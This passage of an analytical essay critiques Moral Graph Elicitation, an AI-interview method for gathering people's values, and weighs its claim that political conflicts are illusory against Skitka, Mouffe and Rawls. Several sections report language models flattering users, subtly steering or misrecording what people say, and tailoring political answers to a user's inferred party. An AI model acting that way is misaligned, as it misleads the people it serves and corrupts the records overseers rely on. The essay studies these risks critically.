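The follow-up project moved from human participants to synthetic data. *Research Applications*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's list of projects, describes the larger graph as "synthetic". In *Wise AI*, a grant page, Klingefjord promised an openly available model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months, with paid workers evaluating the model. His final report on the grant contains only a note that the project had obtained its funding elsewhere and a link to the institute's newsletter.

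The Meaning Alignment Institute released a model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024. According to its model card, the developers started from a small open model by Meta and trained it further on artificial conversations about harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. They used a series of prompts to work out what would be important to attend to in each situation, and trained the model to mark the parts of its answers that a particular value had inspired. For example, it can tag a sentence about extreme sports with the feeling of being fully alive.

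The model shows that attentional policies can be used as a training format. It doesn't test the moral graph, because a language model generated the considerations and the model card mentions no human interviews. The card also says the model has no accompanying paper, and it includes no comparison of how users liked the model. The question that researchers in 2024 expected to answer soon therefore remains open.

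The institute also proposed a moral graph for San Francisco's housing policy disputes, but listed it as unfunded. That would have been a harder test than chatbot advice, because tenants, landlords and homeowners stand to gain or lose money. Klingefjord and colleagues expect that on some questions about power, no value will seem wiser to both sides. The institute's newsletter has since covered other subjects, such as markets run by AI intermediaries and the character of AI models. In late 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed as an open question whether MGE can work with larger and more diverse populations.

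Other researchers have pursued a related idea without testing MGE. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) build principles for AI systems from people's reasons for preferring one answer to another and their general statements of what they want from AI. In one example, a user types a nonsense sentence and two chatbots ask what it means. The annotator preferred the second reply because the first seemed snarky and dismissive, though a reader might guess it was because the second was more detailed.

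People in Bell and colleagues' survey preferred the resulting principles to ones a language model had inferred from choices alone. This supports the general view behind MGE that a choice is easy to misread without its reason. But Bell and colleagues asked why people preferred a chatbot's answer, not what had guided a decision in their own lives, so the results can't show whether MGE's questions about the past add anything.

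## How an AI interviewer can change the answer

In MGE, a language model can change what the survey records at every step, from the first follow-up question to the stories that people vote on. Human interviewers influence respondents too, but one person rarely conducts every interview in a large study.

### From the follow-up question to the story

Suppose a man says "Abortion is murder." One chatbot asks when he last had to protect someone, and he talks about his younger brother. Another asks when his faith last guided him, and he talks about giving to his church when money was short. Both stories may be true and reveal values he holds, but the survey will record only the one its chatbot asked about. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a 2025 review of AI voice interviewers, cites evidence that the standing instructions developers give a model can greatly change which questions it asks.

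The chatbot also sums up most replies before it asks the next question. Say a nurse tells it that she stays late when the ward is short-staffed, because otherwise her colleague Carla would have to cope alone. If the chatbot replies that she seems to value dedication, she probably won't object, since staying late does show dedication. The next question is then about dedication rather than about Carla.

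Because the software merges duplicates, GPT-4's wording of the first person's card became the wording for everyone whose value matched it later. The card "Igniting Curiosity" includes an instruction for ChatGPT to look for moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, which it can't see in a typed conversation. The card doesn't show whether that phrase came from a participant, perhaps thinking of a child at the kitchen table, or from GPT-4.

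The stories are the most openly persuasive part. In the one about discipline and curiosity, the parent now understands that curiosity can be "a more powerful driver for personal growth and achievement". A good writer could just as easily describe a parent who relied on curiosity, found that it ran out partway through teaching the multiplication tables, and then learned the worth of discipline.

Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the stories are open to model bias and that nobody knows how much a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest using real accounts of changed values from participants' chats instead. They could also have GPT-4 write two versions of each story, one with the change in values reversed, and show each version to half the participants. If majorities approved of both changes, the votes would mostly reflect how persuasively the stories were written.

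### Accepting a draft

Participants can correct their cards, but their acceptance of a draft is weak evidence that it is accurate. In their criticism of values-as-text, Edelman and colleagues argue that after a long dialogue with an AI system, it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they "simply accept". If users are satisfied, the system may have understood them or subtly manipulated them, "with no clear way to tell the difference". Models also tend to flatter and agree with people, which makes their suggestions easier to accept.

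Edelman and colleagues consider MGE less vulnerable to this because it restricts what counts as a value. But it restricts a card's content and format, not who thought of it, so their argument applies to MGE too. They also list as an open question how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

Accepting a card can be weak evidence that it is accurate. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all cards are accurate and half are plausible but inaccurate, and that people accept 97 percent of the accurate cards and 85 percent of the inaccurate ones. Then 0.97/(0.97 + 0.85), or about 53 percent, of the accepted cards would be accurate, only slightly more than the 50 percent of all cards. Rejections would be more informative, since only 0.03/(0.03 + 0.15), or about 17 percent, of the rejected cards would be accurate.

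The trial didn't measure how often people accept a plausible card that is wrong, which is the figure that matters most here. Researchers could measure it by showing some participants a card from a stranger's interview on the same topic and counting how many accept it. The trial came close to this, since 95 percent of participants said their merged card represented them well and many of those cards came from other people's interviews. But the software had chosen the cards for their similarity, so the 95 percent figure may just mean it chose well.

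Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used a somewhat better procedure for opinions. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 characters about a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4.1 summarised each position, and participants could edit the summary before rating how much they agreed with it. If someone gives a lukewarm rating to a summary of their own opinion, that suggests something is wrong with the summary. The researchers could also compare each summary with the person's original words. In MGE, participants don't write down what they pay attention to before the chatbot starts asking questions, so the only text available for this comparison is their first message, which may be a slogan.

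Researchers in other fields have also had to distinguish acceptance from accuracy. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), respondents generally rated their interviews with an AI system positively, but the paper calls the results "AI-mediated artifacts" and treats the accuracy of the transcripts as untested. The term fits values cards even better, because the model that leads the conversation also interprets it to produce the card.

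### Changing a person's view or only the record of it

Language models can change what people say they believe, at least when researchers instruct the models to do so. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT talked with each person for three rounds and was instructed to persuade them without saying anything untrue.

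Among participants who had not been warned about bias, agreement with the belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. About 34 percent dropped the belief entirely or switched to the opposite statement. Some of this fall may have had nothing to do with the chatbot, because the researchers selected people who had just agreed with a statement, and some of them would have agreed less the second time anyway. Every group talked to ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how much agreement would have fallen without it.

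The researchers mainly tested whether warnings of political bias would weaken the persuasion. In the strongest warning, participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards sources favouring the other party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less than without a warning. They also wrote more and argued more.

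A values interview might benefit from a similar warning, for example that the chatbot may attribute to people things they didn't say, because participants who argue are more likely to correct a bad card. But the political warnings also made people less willing to have such a conversation again, and most of the persuasive effect remained.

Kim and colleagues found much less persuasion. Their chatbot posed as a Democrat or a Republican and agreed or disagreed with the participant for up to four exchanges. Participants' positions didn't shift meaningfully, even when the chatbot disagreed with them. Their feelings about the two parties did change, but most of these effects had disappeared in a follow-up at least four weeks later.

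Neither experiment tested a values interview. MGE's chatbot wasn't instructed to persuade people of a position, so it probably changes few convictions. The greater risk is that it records people's values inaccurately. The nurse may leave the interview with her values unchanged but with a card about dedication that misses what she cares about. Persuasion experiments can't detect this error, because they measure attitudes with fixed questions that the chatbot didn't write.

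### A different answer for a Republican

A model may also adjust to the respondent's politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 answers to political survey questions from six models. They varied only what the asker said about their own politics, and compared the models' answers to 500 especially partisan questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

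| The asker's stated politics | Share of questions on which models answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By the paper's main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left. The models already answered more like Democrats, so they had less room to move left. They also seemed to treat the asker as left-leaning. When the researchers asked which answer the person behind an unmarked question wanted, the models named the Democratic one 75 percent of the time.

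The audit didn't test a values interview either. Its models answered political questions, whereas an interviewer asks about someone's life and describes what it hears. Still, an interviewer often learns a good deal about a participant's politics or religion from the first message.

Accommodation could make the parties look more different than they are. Suppose two women each say they take their children to see their grandmother every Sunday. The interviewer might give a card about tradition to the one who mentioned voting Republican and a card about caring relationships to the one who mentioned voting Democratic.

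A model with a fixed slant would have the opposite effect. If it described everyone's values in the same language, cards from both parties would become more alike, and the survey would overstate how much people agree. This would be a bigger problem for MGE, because its designers emphasize such agreement.

Researchers can look for both faults without recruiting new participants. They could take finished transcripts, change only the party or religion a participant mentions, and have the model write each card again. Any consistent difference between the two sets of cards would come from the changed party or religion.

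### AI and human interviewers compared

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports what they describe as the first direct comparison of data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews. They randomly assigned 41 university students to either a chatbot interviewer or a trained but non-expert human one. Both groups used the same typed chat and interview guide. The questions were about past events, as in MGE. Students described one time when they needed help with their studies and got it, and another when they needed help but didn't ask. The chatbot used a small open model and asked a fixed list of main questions, but it could write its own follow-ups.

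| Average per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Total characters | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1–5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The chatbot collected more text in about the same time because it wrote a question in 3 seconds, while the humans took 39. Individual answers to the human interviewers were longer and slightly more specific, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points in specificity, which would be considerable on a five-point scale. The researchers also had to discard the chatbot's first day of interviews because it had repeated questions and, in one case, produced long passages unrelated to the interview.

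Five of the 20 people the chatbot interviewed used a button to skip questions, and none of the 21 people a human interviewed did. The five may have found the later follow-ups repetitive, or felt less awkward about refusing a machine. If they felt less awkward, that could help in a values interview, where someone without an answer should skip the question rather than invent a reason.

These results don't show whether the chatbot's interviews were more or less accurate. Coders rated the answers for detail and relevance, so a detail that a student made up to satisfy a third follow-up would score as well as one the student remembered. Researchers have largely judged automated interviewing by its output, as *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) notes, but a leading question can produce output that looks very good.

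For *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had 571 people in Germany discuss migration with a chatbot and then fill in a questionnaire with the migration questions from the country's main election study. The interviews showed that groups with similar questionnaire scores could think about migration in markedly different ways. People who finished the interview rated it at least as highly as the questionnaire. The study had no human interviewers for comparison, and because the interview always came first, it may have influenced the questionnaire answers.

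Wuttke and colleagues cite other research that found expert human interviewers still get richer answers than AI systems do. They also cite AI-led interviews that predicted what individuals would do six months later. Nobody has reported a similar test for values cards.

### One interviewer for everyone

The strongest argument for an AI interviewer is that it can ask every respondent follow-up questions at low cost. Few research budgets would cover 500 long interviews by trained people, so the practical alternative is often a form with no follow-ups.

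Researchers can also publish the AI interviewer's instructions, as Guven et al. and Klingefjord et al. did. A critic who suspects that an instruction produces leading questions can change it and run the interviews again. Even a detailed guide for human interviewers leaves out much of what they do in the conversation.

But the same instructions can produce a different interviewer on a different model. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their prompts on GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o, the interviewer lost focus and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. MGE's 2023 prompts might produce quite different interviews on a current model. Guven and colleagues recommend models that researchers can store and run on their own computers, since a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

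Using one interviewer for everyone also means that its errors don't cancel out. Suppose each human interviewer's habits push the share of religious cards up or down by a typical 5 percentage points, independently of the others. Across 25 interviewers with equal workloads, the typical error in the average is 5/√25, or 1 point. A single model with the same 5-point slant would still be off by 5 points after interviewing a million people. Human interviewers can share a slant too, especially if they all come from the same university department, but researchers can compare them with one another, which isn't possible in a study that uses only one model.

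### A test of the interviewer's influence

Researchers could measure the influence of an AI interviewer by assigning interviewers at random. Suppose 2,000 people answer the same question. Before the interview, each writes a few sentences about a past choice and what they noticed while making it. The researchers then divide them into five groups of 400. Four groups talk to chatbots, one for each combination of two models and two sets of instructions, and the fifth talks to trained humans through the same chat window. The human group is necessary because different models can share a slant, as all six did in the political audit.

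With random assignment, the groups should hold similar values on average. If 30 percent of one model's cards mention religion and 15 percent of the other's do, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of that difference is only about 3 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a smaller difference, such as 25 versus 20 percent, the researchers would need a larger study, with about 1,100 people per group.

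A week later, participants would try to pick their own card from a set of four. The other three should come from people who had the same interviewer and described similar choices. The researchers should remove the titles and reword all four cards, so that nobody can identify their own by remembering a phrase. Random guesses would be right 25 percent of the time. Most participants would probably come back, since 82 percent of those in Kim and colleagues' study returned after at least four weeks.

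| | Most people recognise their card | Few people do |
|---|---|---|
| Cards are similar across interviewers | The interviewer matters little, and the cards are personal | The cards may be too general to tell people apart |
| Cards differ by interviewer | Interviewers bring out different values, or persuade people to adopt them | The cards may reflect the interviewer more than the participant |

People might recognise a card as their own because the chatbot persuaded them of it. Outside readers could test this by trying to match each card with what its owner wrote before the interview. If they succeed much more often than chance, at least part of the card's content predates the interview.

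The researchers could also find out which step causes a difference. Having both models write a card from the same transcript would isolate the effect of the writing. For the stories, they could adapt the design of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which randomly assigned people to a conversation or a single model-written message and measured their attitudes before and after. MGE's designers could start with the card-writing comparison, because it needs only the transcripts they collected in 2023.

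## Political convictions that may not reduce to personal values

Even a perfectly neutral interviewer would turn people's initial political positions into personal values. Klingefjord and colleagues, who designed MGE, think little is lost this way. They write that value conflicts are "often illusory", mainly because one side has offered a slogan instead of a value, and the value behind the slogan may not conflict with the other side's.

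### The argument in steps

The claim is brief, so the argument behind it needs some reconstruction:

1. When people seem to disagree about values, often at least one of them has stated a slogan or some other political position.
2. A political position is not itself a value. If it rests on a value, that is a personal value, which the person uses in their own choices.
3. The personal values behind opposing positions usually don't conflict, or both sides can accept a third value as wiser.
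4. People who agree on those values have settled what mattered in their dispute.
5. If some conflict remains, leaving it out of the record favours neither side.
6. Therefore many value conflicts are illusory, and a survey loses little by recording personal values in place of political positions.

Klingefjord and colleagues come close to stating the first three premises. They don't state premises 4 and 5 in this form, but the conclusion about what a survey loses requires both. Political convictions that people hold as moral truths challenge premise 2, disputes that persist even when people agree on values challenge premise 4, and critics of political consensus would reject premise 5.

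The conclusion that such conflicts are illusory is partly true by definition. Under Definition 4.3, only a set of constitutive attentional policies is a value, so a clash between "Abortion is murder" and "My body, my choice" can't be a conflict of values, though it plainly is one in the ordinary sense. To show that the conflict is illusory in the ordinary sense too, one would need evidence that the disagreement fades once both speakers have described their personal values. But the Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed on values for ChatGPT "despite having different views about abortion itself", so by its account the original disagreement remained.

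### Positions held as moral convictions

The psychologist Linda Skitka has spent two decades studying people who regard a political position as a matter of right and wrong. She asks people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral convictions, and how closely it is connected to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. They usually answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". She uses these answers instead of deciding in advance which issues are moral. One person may oppose a new tax on principle while his neighbour opposes it just as firmly because it would cost her money.

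In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis tested in four studies whether such positions are simply strong opinions. After they controlled for other signs of a strong attitude, such as importance and certainty, people with stronger moral conviction still wanted more social and physical distance from those who disagreed with them. In the fourth study, groups whose members disagreed about a moralised issue were less cooperative and had more trouble agreeing even on a procedure for resolving the disagreement.

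People also hold to their moral convictions when an authority rules against them. For *Limits on Legitimacy* (2009), Skitka, Bauman and Lytle surveyed a nationally representative sample of 727 American adults before and after the Supreme Court ruled in Oregon's favour on physician-assisted suicide. People whose moral convictions conflicted with the ruling thought it less fair and were less willing to accept it, even if they had considered the Court legitimate beforehand.

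Peer pressure, which Klingefjord and colleagues mention as one reason people adopt an ideology, doesn't explain such positions well either. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka put people who opposed torture into a group whose other members seemed to support it. The more strongly participants held their opposition as a moral conviction, the less they gave way to the group.

This research shows that many political positions are more than borrowed phrases or preferences, but it doesn't quite show that they can't be reduced to personal values. Skitka asks people whether a position is connected to their core moral beliefs, and someone who answers "very much" may mean that it follows from a deeper value, as MGE's designers would expect. Her evidence is also self-reported. If people can't say why they chose a pair of stockings, they may not know whether their view on torture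 comes from principle or from their upbringing.

Before the Civil War, some American Quakers refused to buy or sell goods that enslaved people produced. Suppose MGE's chatbot had interviewed a Philadelphia shopkeeper who did this. He begins with "Slavery is theft", and the chatbot asks about a choice he has made. He describes turning away a shipment of cheap sugar, and gets a card about noticing whose labour went into the things he sells, which leaves out his claim that slavery is theft.

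The card would be accurate, and he might be pleased with it, but he could follow it perfectly while slavery continued a hundred miles to the south. He believed that nobody may own another person, and that this applied even to planters who sincerely saw nothing wrong with it. His conviction was mainly about what other people must not do. A card that guides only his own conduct, such as his choices about sugar, leaves out the demand he made on everyone.

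A defender of MGE could answer that voting and signing petitions are choices too. When the shopkeeper votes, he may pay attention to whether a candidate would let one person own another, and he may consider doing so part of living well. Definition 4.2 would count that as a constitutive attentional policy, even though it concerns politics. A values card could therefore record his conviction, and the institute has written cards based on famous democratic texts.

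In practice, the 2023 design worked against this. The Meaning Alignment Institute wrote that the interview was "designed to filter out collective goals, surfacing only collective values". Its post doesn't explain how to distinguish these goals from values, and ending slavery is a collective goal in the ordinary sense. The rating prompt described earlier also treated strong judgements about other people's lives as a sign of ideology.

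MGE's designers treat political positions more favorably in their later work. Edelman and colleagues discuss two people who disagree about free speech. One values it because it helps a society find the truth, while the other worries that harmful speech threatens people's dignity and safety. Edelman and colleagues call these reasoned positions, grounded in different visions of collective flourishing, and object that a model based on preferences would make them look like differences of taste. They also fault present institutions for making collective goals hard to express. In education, for example, they say debates about test scores crowd out the aim of raising creative or well-rounded citizens. An interview that filters out collective goals would have the same fault.

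So premise 2 is false as a general claim, though "slogan" fairly describes what some participants typed. A simple way to sort the two kinds of participant would be for the chatbot to ask Skitka's two questions about their first message after the card is finished. If someone answers "very much" to both and the card doesn't mention the position, the survey could keep the position as a separate entry.

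### Agreed on the advice, divided on the law

Suppose premises 2 and 3 were true, and both sides of the abortion dispute agreed on the values that did well in the trial. These included "Informed Autonomy" and "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own faith and conscience.

These work well enough as guidance for advising a woman who is considering an abortion. An adviser who follows the first would presumably make sure she understands her options, including adoption and help with raising a child, and leave the decision to her. An adviser who follows the second would ask what her faith means to her and what she could do in good conscience. Two friends who vote for opposite parties could both give this advice without lying about their politics.

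Then someone asks both friends whether abortion should be legal. The table gives arguments that each could build on the same values.

| Shared value | For legal abortion | Against legal abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Informed Autonomy | An informed woman should decide, so the law should not decide for her | Nobody's autonomy extends to ending another person's life |
| Faith-anchored personal growth | Consciences differ, so the state should not enforce one of them | Faith teaches that the unborn are persons, and the law should protect persons |

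To get from either value to a law, the friends need at least two more premises, one about whether the fetus counts as a person and one about what the state may enforce. People can combine these premises in unexpected ways. In Bruce's interviews, for example, Ian wanted abortion to be legal although he thought life begins at conception.

Campaigners already use these values as arguments about the law. The National Women's Law Center's *Abortion Values Primer* (NWLC, 2022) lists autonomy and faith among the values that support legal abortion, and argues that everyone should be able to follow their "own beliefs, faith, and conscience" when deciding about a pregnancy. By contrast, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention argues in a white paper on bioethics (ERLC, 2025) that human dignity and moral personhood "are not built upon claims of autonomy" but come from having been created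 in God's image.

Both winning values are closer in wording to the first document than to the second. This matters little when advising one woman, since even a firm opponent of abortion usually has to leave the decision to her. But in a debate about the law, "respect her conscience" is one side's conclusion, so anyone who applied the two values to legislation would be taking that side, perhaps without noticing.

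Even a much more specific religious value leaves room for disagreement. In a survey on a Wheaton College page, 172 responses dealt with how to affirm the image of God in everyone. In 48 of them (28 percent), students at the evangelical college in Illinois wrote that fetuses bear that image from conception and that abortion is wrong or a form of killing. Others stressed listening to mothers without judging them or wanted to address poverty and healthcare, and almost a dozen cited the woman's bodily autonomy or moral agency. Some of these answers are compatible, and the sample is small and unusually religious. But if students who share a faith and a phrase apply that phrase this differently, nationwide agreement on a card can't be expected to settle much about the law.

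Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that the moral graph ties values to contexts. A link may mean only that one value is wiser than another "when advising someone in distress", which implies nothing about legislation. Some disputes disappear once people specify the context. For example, two people who argue about free speech in general may find that they both want open debate in a university seminar and strict moderation in a chat room for ten-year-olds.

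The reply succeeds for the trial itself, because participants were asked how a chatbot should answer a question and their agreement on that is a real result. It succeeds less well for the larger hopes attached to the trial. After reporting the results, the Meaning Alignment Institute suggested that people might all come to agree on how a wise AI should behave, and even on what would make democracy and the economy wiser. The trial provides no evidence for the suggestion about democracy and the economy.

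People can also disagree about which context applies. To someone who thinks the fetus is a person, the girl's question concerns a third party whose life is at stake, and the context "advising someone in distress" leaves out that third party. A language model wrote the contexts. Participants saw them when they voted, but none of the four possible answers let them say that the model had misdescribed the situation.

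### Mouffe against consensus

Some disagreements remain after all this, and MGE leaves them out of the graph. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe gives reasons to distrust that step. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that conflict between groups with incompatible projects is a permanent part of politics. She thinks a democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas without questioning each other's right to defend them, rather than try to remove the conflict. She calls this agonism. On her view, any consensus is "a temporary result of a provisional hegemony", which means that some group has won for now and that calling the outcome a consensus hides both the victory and the people who lost.

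Her argument helps explain how leaving a disagreement out of a record can favour one side. Suppose tenants want a cap on rents and landlords don't, and a public consultation reports only what both accept, such as that homes should be safe and that people should treat each other with respect. The report is accurate, but because it omits the demand for a cap, rents stay uncapped and the landlords get what they want without having to argue for it.

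In MGE the existing arrangement is the model's default. Klingefjord and colleagues say that where the graph contains no recommendation, it "would be pluralistic and allow for model discretion". That discretion comes from the model's earlier training, which a company controls. The default won't necessarily be conservative, since the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit answered more like Democrats than Republicans. But it would still decide the questions that most divided people, without anyone having voted for it.

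Mouffe also objects to the vocabulary of consensus. In *On the Political* (2005), she argues that politicians increasingly present political struggles as being between right and wrong instead of right and left, which makes opponents look like bad people rather than people with a different programme. MGE's votes on wisdom carry a similar risk. If a tenant's value loses in a moral graph, the record implies that she has something to learn, whereas a tenant who loses an election has been outvoted and may win next time.

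She predicts that conflict will return in a worse form if it has no legitimate outlet. One of her examples is Austria, where the two main parties shared power for years and Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party grew by attacking both. The example fits her theory, but immigration and unease about the economy could explain much of the party's rise. She is also vague about what an institution should do after the argument, when it still has to set a rent policy or decide how a chatbot answers.

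### Rawls on shared ground

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls makes the best-known case for looking for shared ground. He asks how people with deeply different religions and philosophies can live under the same laws without one group imposing its views on the others. His answer is an overlapping consensus, in which they accept the same basic political principles for different reasons. A Catholic may support religious freedom because faith must be free to be sincere, and an atheist because she doesn't want clergy running her school. Rawls thinks this is more stable than a truce, since each of them would still support religious freedom even if their own side became strong enough to abolish it.

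This is a good argument for something like MGE. A chatbot that millions of people use has to answer the girl somehow, and an answer that people on both sides can respect for their own reasons is better than one that half the country regards as propaganda. The two thinkers are closer than their reputations suggest. Mouffe herself accepts that adversaries need to share a commitment to liberty and equality, although they will fight over what the words mean.

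But Rawls does not support the claim that the conflicts are illusory. He thought reasonable people would keep disagreeing about the deepest questions as long as they were free to think, because the evidence is complex, the concepts are vague and people's experience differs. He sought agreement only on a limited set of principles, mainly for constitutions and basic justice.

Rawls's own attempt to apply public reason to abortion shows how hard it is to do so neutrally. In a footnote, he suggested that any reasonable balance of respect for human life, the continuation of society and the equality of women would give a woman the right to end a pregnancy in the first three months. Opponents of abortion could accept all three values but reject his view of how they balance. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls wrote that the footnote had expressed his opinion and wasn't meant as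 an argument.

On balance, Rawls's argument justifies using shared values to decide how the chatbot speaks, and Mouffe's is a good reason not to treat those values as the full record of what people think. A survey can identify shared values and also record disagreement. Polis already shows what each opinion group supports as well as what the groups have in common, and a moral graph could do the same by including its rejected links.

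### What the designers concede about power

MGE's designers don't claim that every conflict can be resolved. They say they leave out links on which people can't agree, which happened about 4 percent of the time. This is more honest than declaring a winner, but the low figure doesn't show that conflict is rare, because the interview had steered people away from political positions before anyone voted. Premise 5 would be easier to defend if the designers published the omitted links as open disputes, with the votes on each side.

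The institute also concedes that some questions are about power. In August 2023 it distinguished two uses of democracy. One pools what many people know to find an outcome that is good for everyone. The other decides who wins and who loses, for example by making sure that rulers lose when their rule harms everybody else. The institute wrote that its process "should not be used" for the second and should resist misuse by the powerful against the powerless or by majorities against minorities.

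The designers look for cycles in the votes to detect such cases. If each group defends its own interests, group A will vote that its value is wiser than group B's, and group B will vote the opposite, which creates a cycle. The 2023 plan was to remove the links involved, erase the related votes, and leave the issue to another procedure.

This works only while the software looks at individual votes or discards contested links. The paper's rule creates a link whenever a majority agrees, and with only two values a majority can never produce a cycle, however bitter the dispute. Suppose nine people from group A and six from group B vote on two values, and everyone votes for their own side's value. The graph gets one link in A's favour and no cycle. The stricter rule that the institute described in October 2023 would probably drop this link, since six of 15 is a substantial minority. Under the simple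 majority rule, the larger group would override the smaller one in the way the institute wanted to prevent.

The institute also hopes minorities will do well because they know things others don't. People without health insurance, for example, may have noticed how a hospital's rules affect patients who can't pay, and others may recognise their values as wiser after reading them. That could happen, and it is a better answer to Mouffe than leaving conflicts out. But it depends on the minority taking part, and no enslaved person would have written a card for a moral graph built from eligible voters in Charleston in 1850. It also depends on the majority being willing to learn from the minority.

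For the conflicts that remain, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest either separate personalised models or another method, such as voting. Using personalised models would mean giving up the institute's aim of one model that people of all parties consider wise. It also would not resolve disputes about the law, because tenants and landlords on the same street are subject to the same rent laws even if they use different chatbots.

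Voting is the better suggestion, and Rawls would agree. He held that citizens who can't settle a question by argument should vote on it, and that the losers can accept the result as binding while still arguing that it is wrong. Skitka's findings suggest that many people with moral convictions won't accept it so readily, but every way of deciding such questions has this problem. The harder problem for MGE is that people would have to vote on political positions, which the interview set aside. Somebody has to put a proposal such as "cap the rents" on the ballot, and values cards about safe homes and mutual respect don't specify one.
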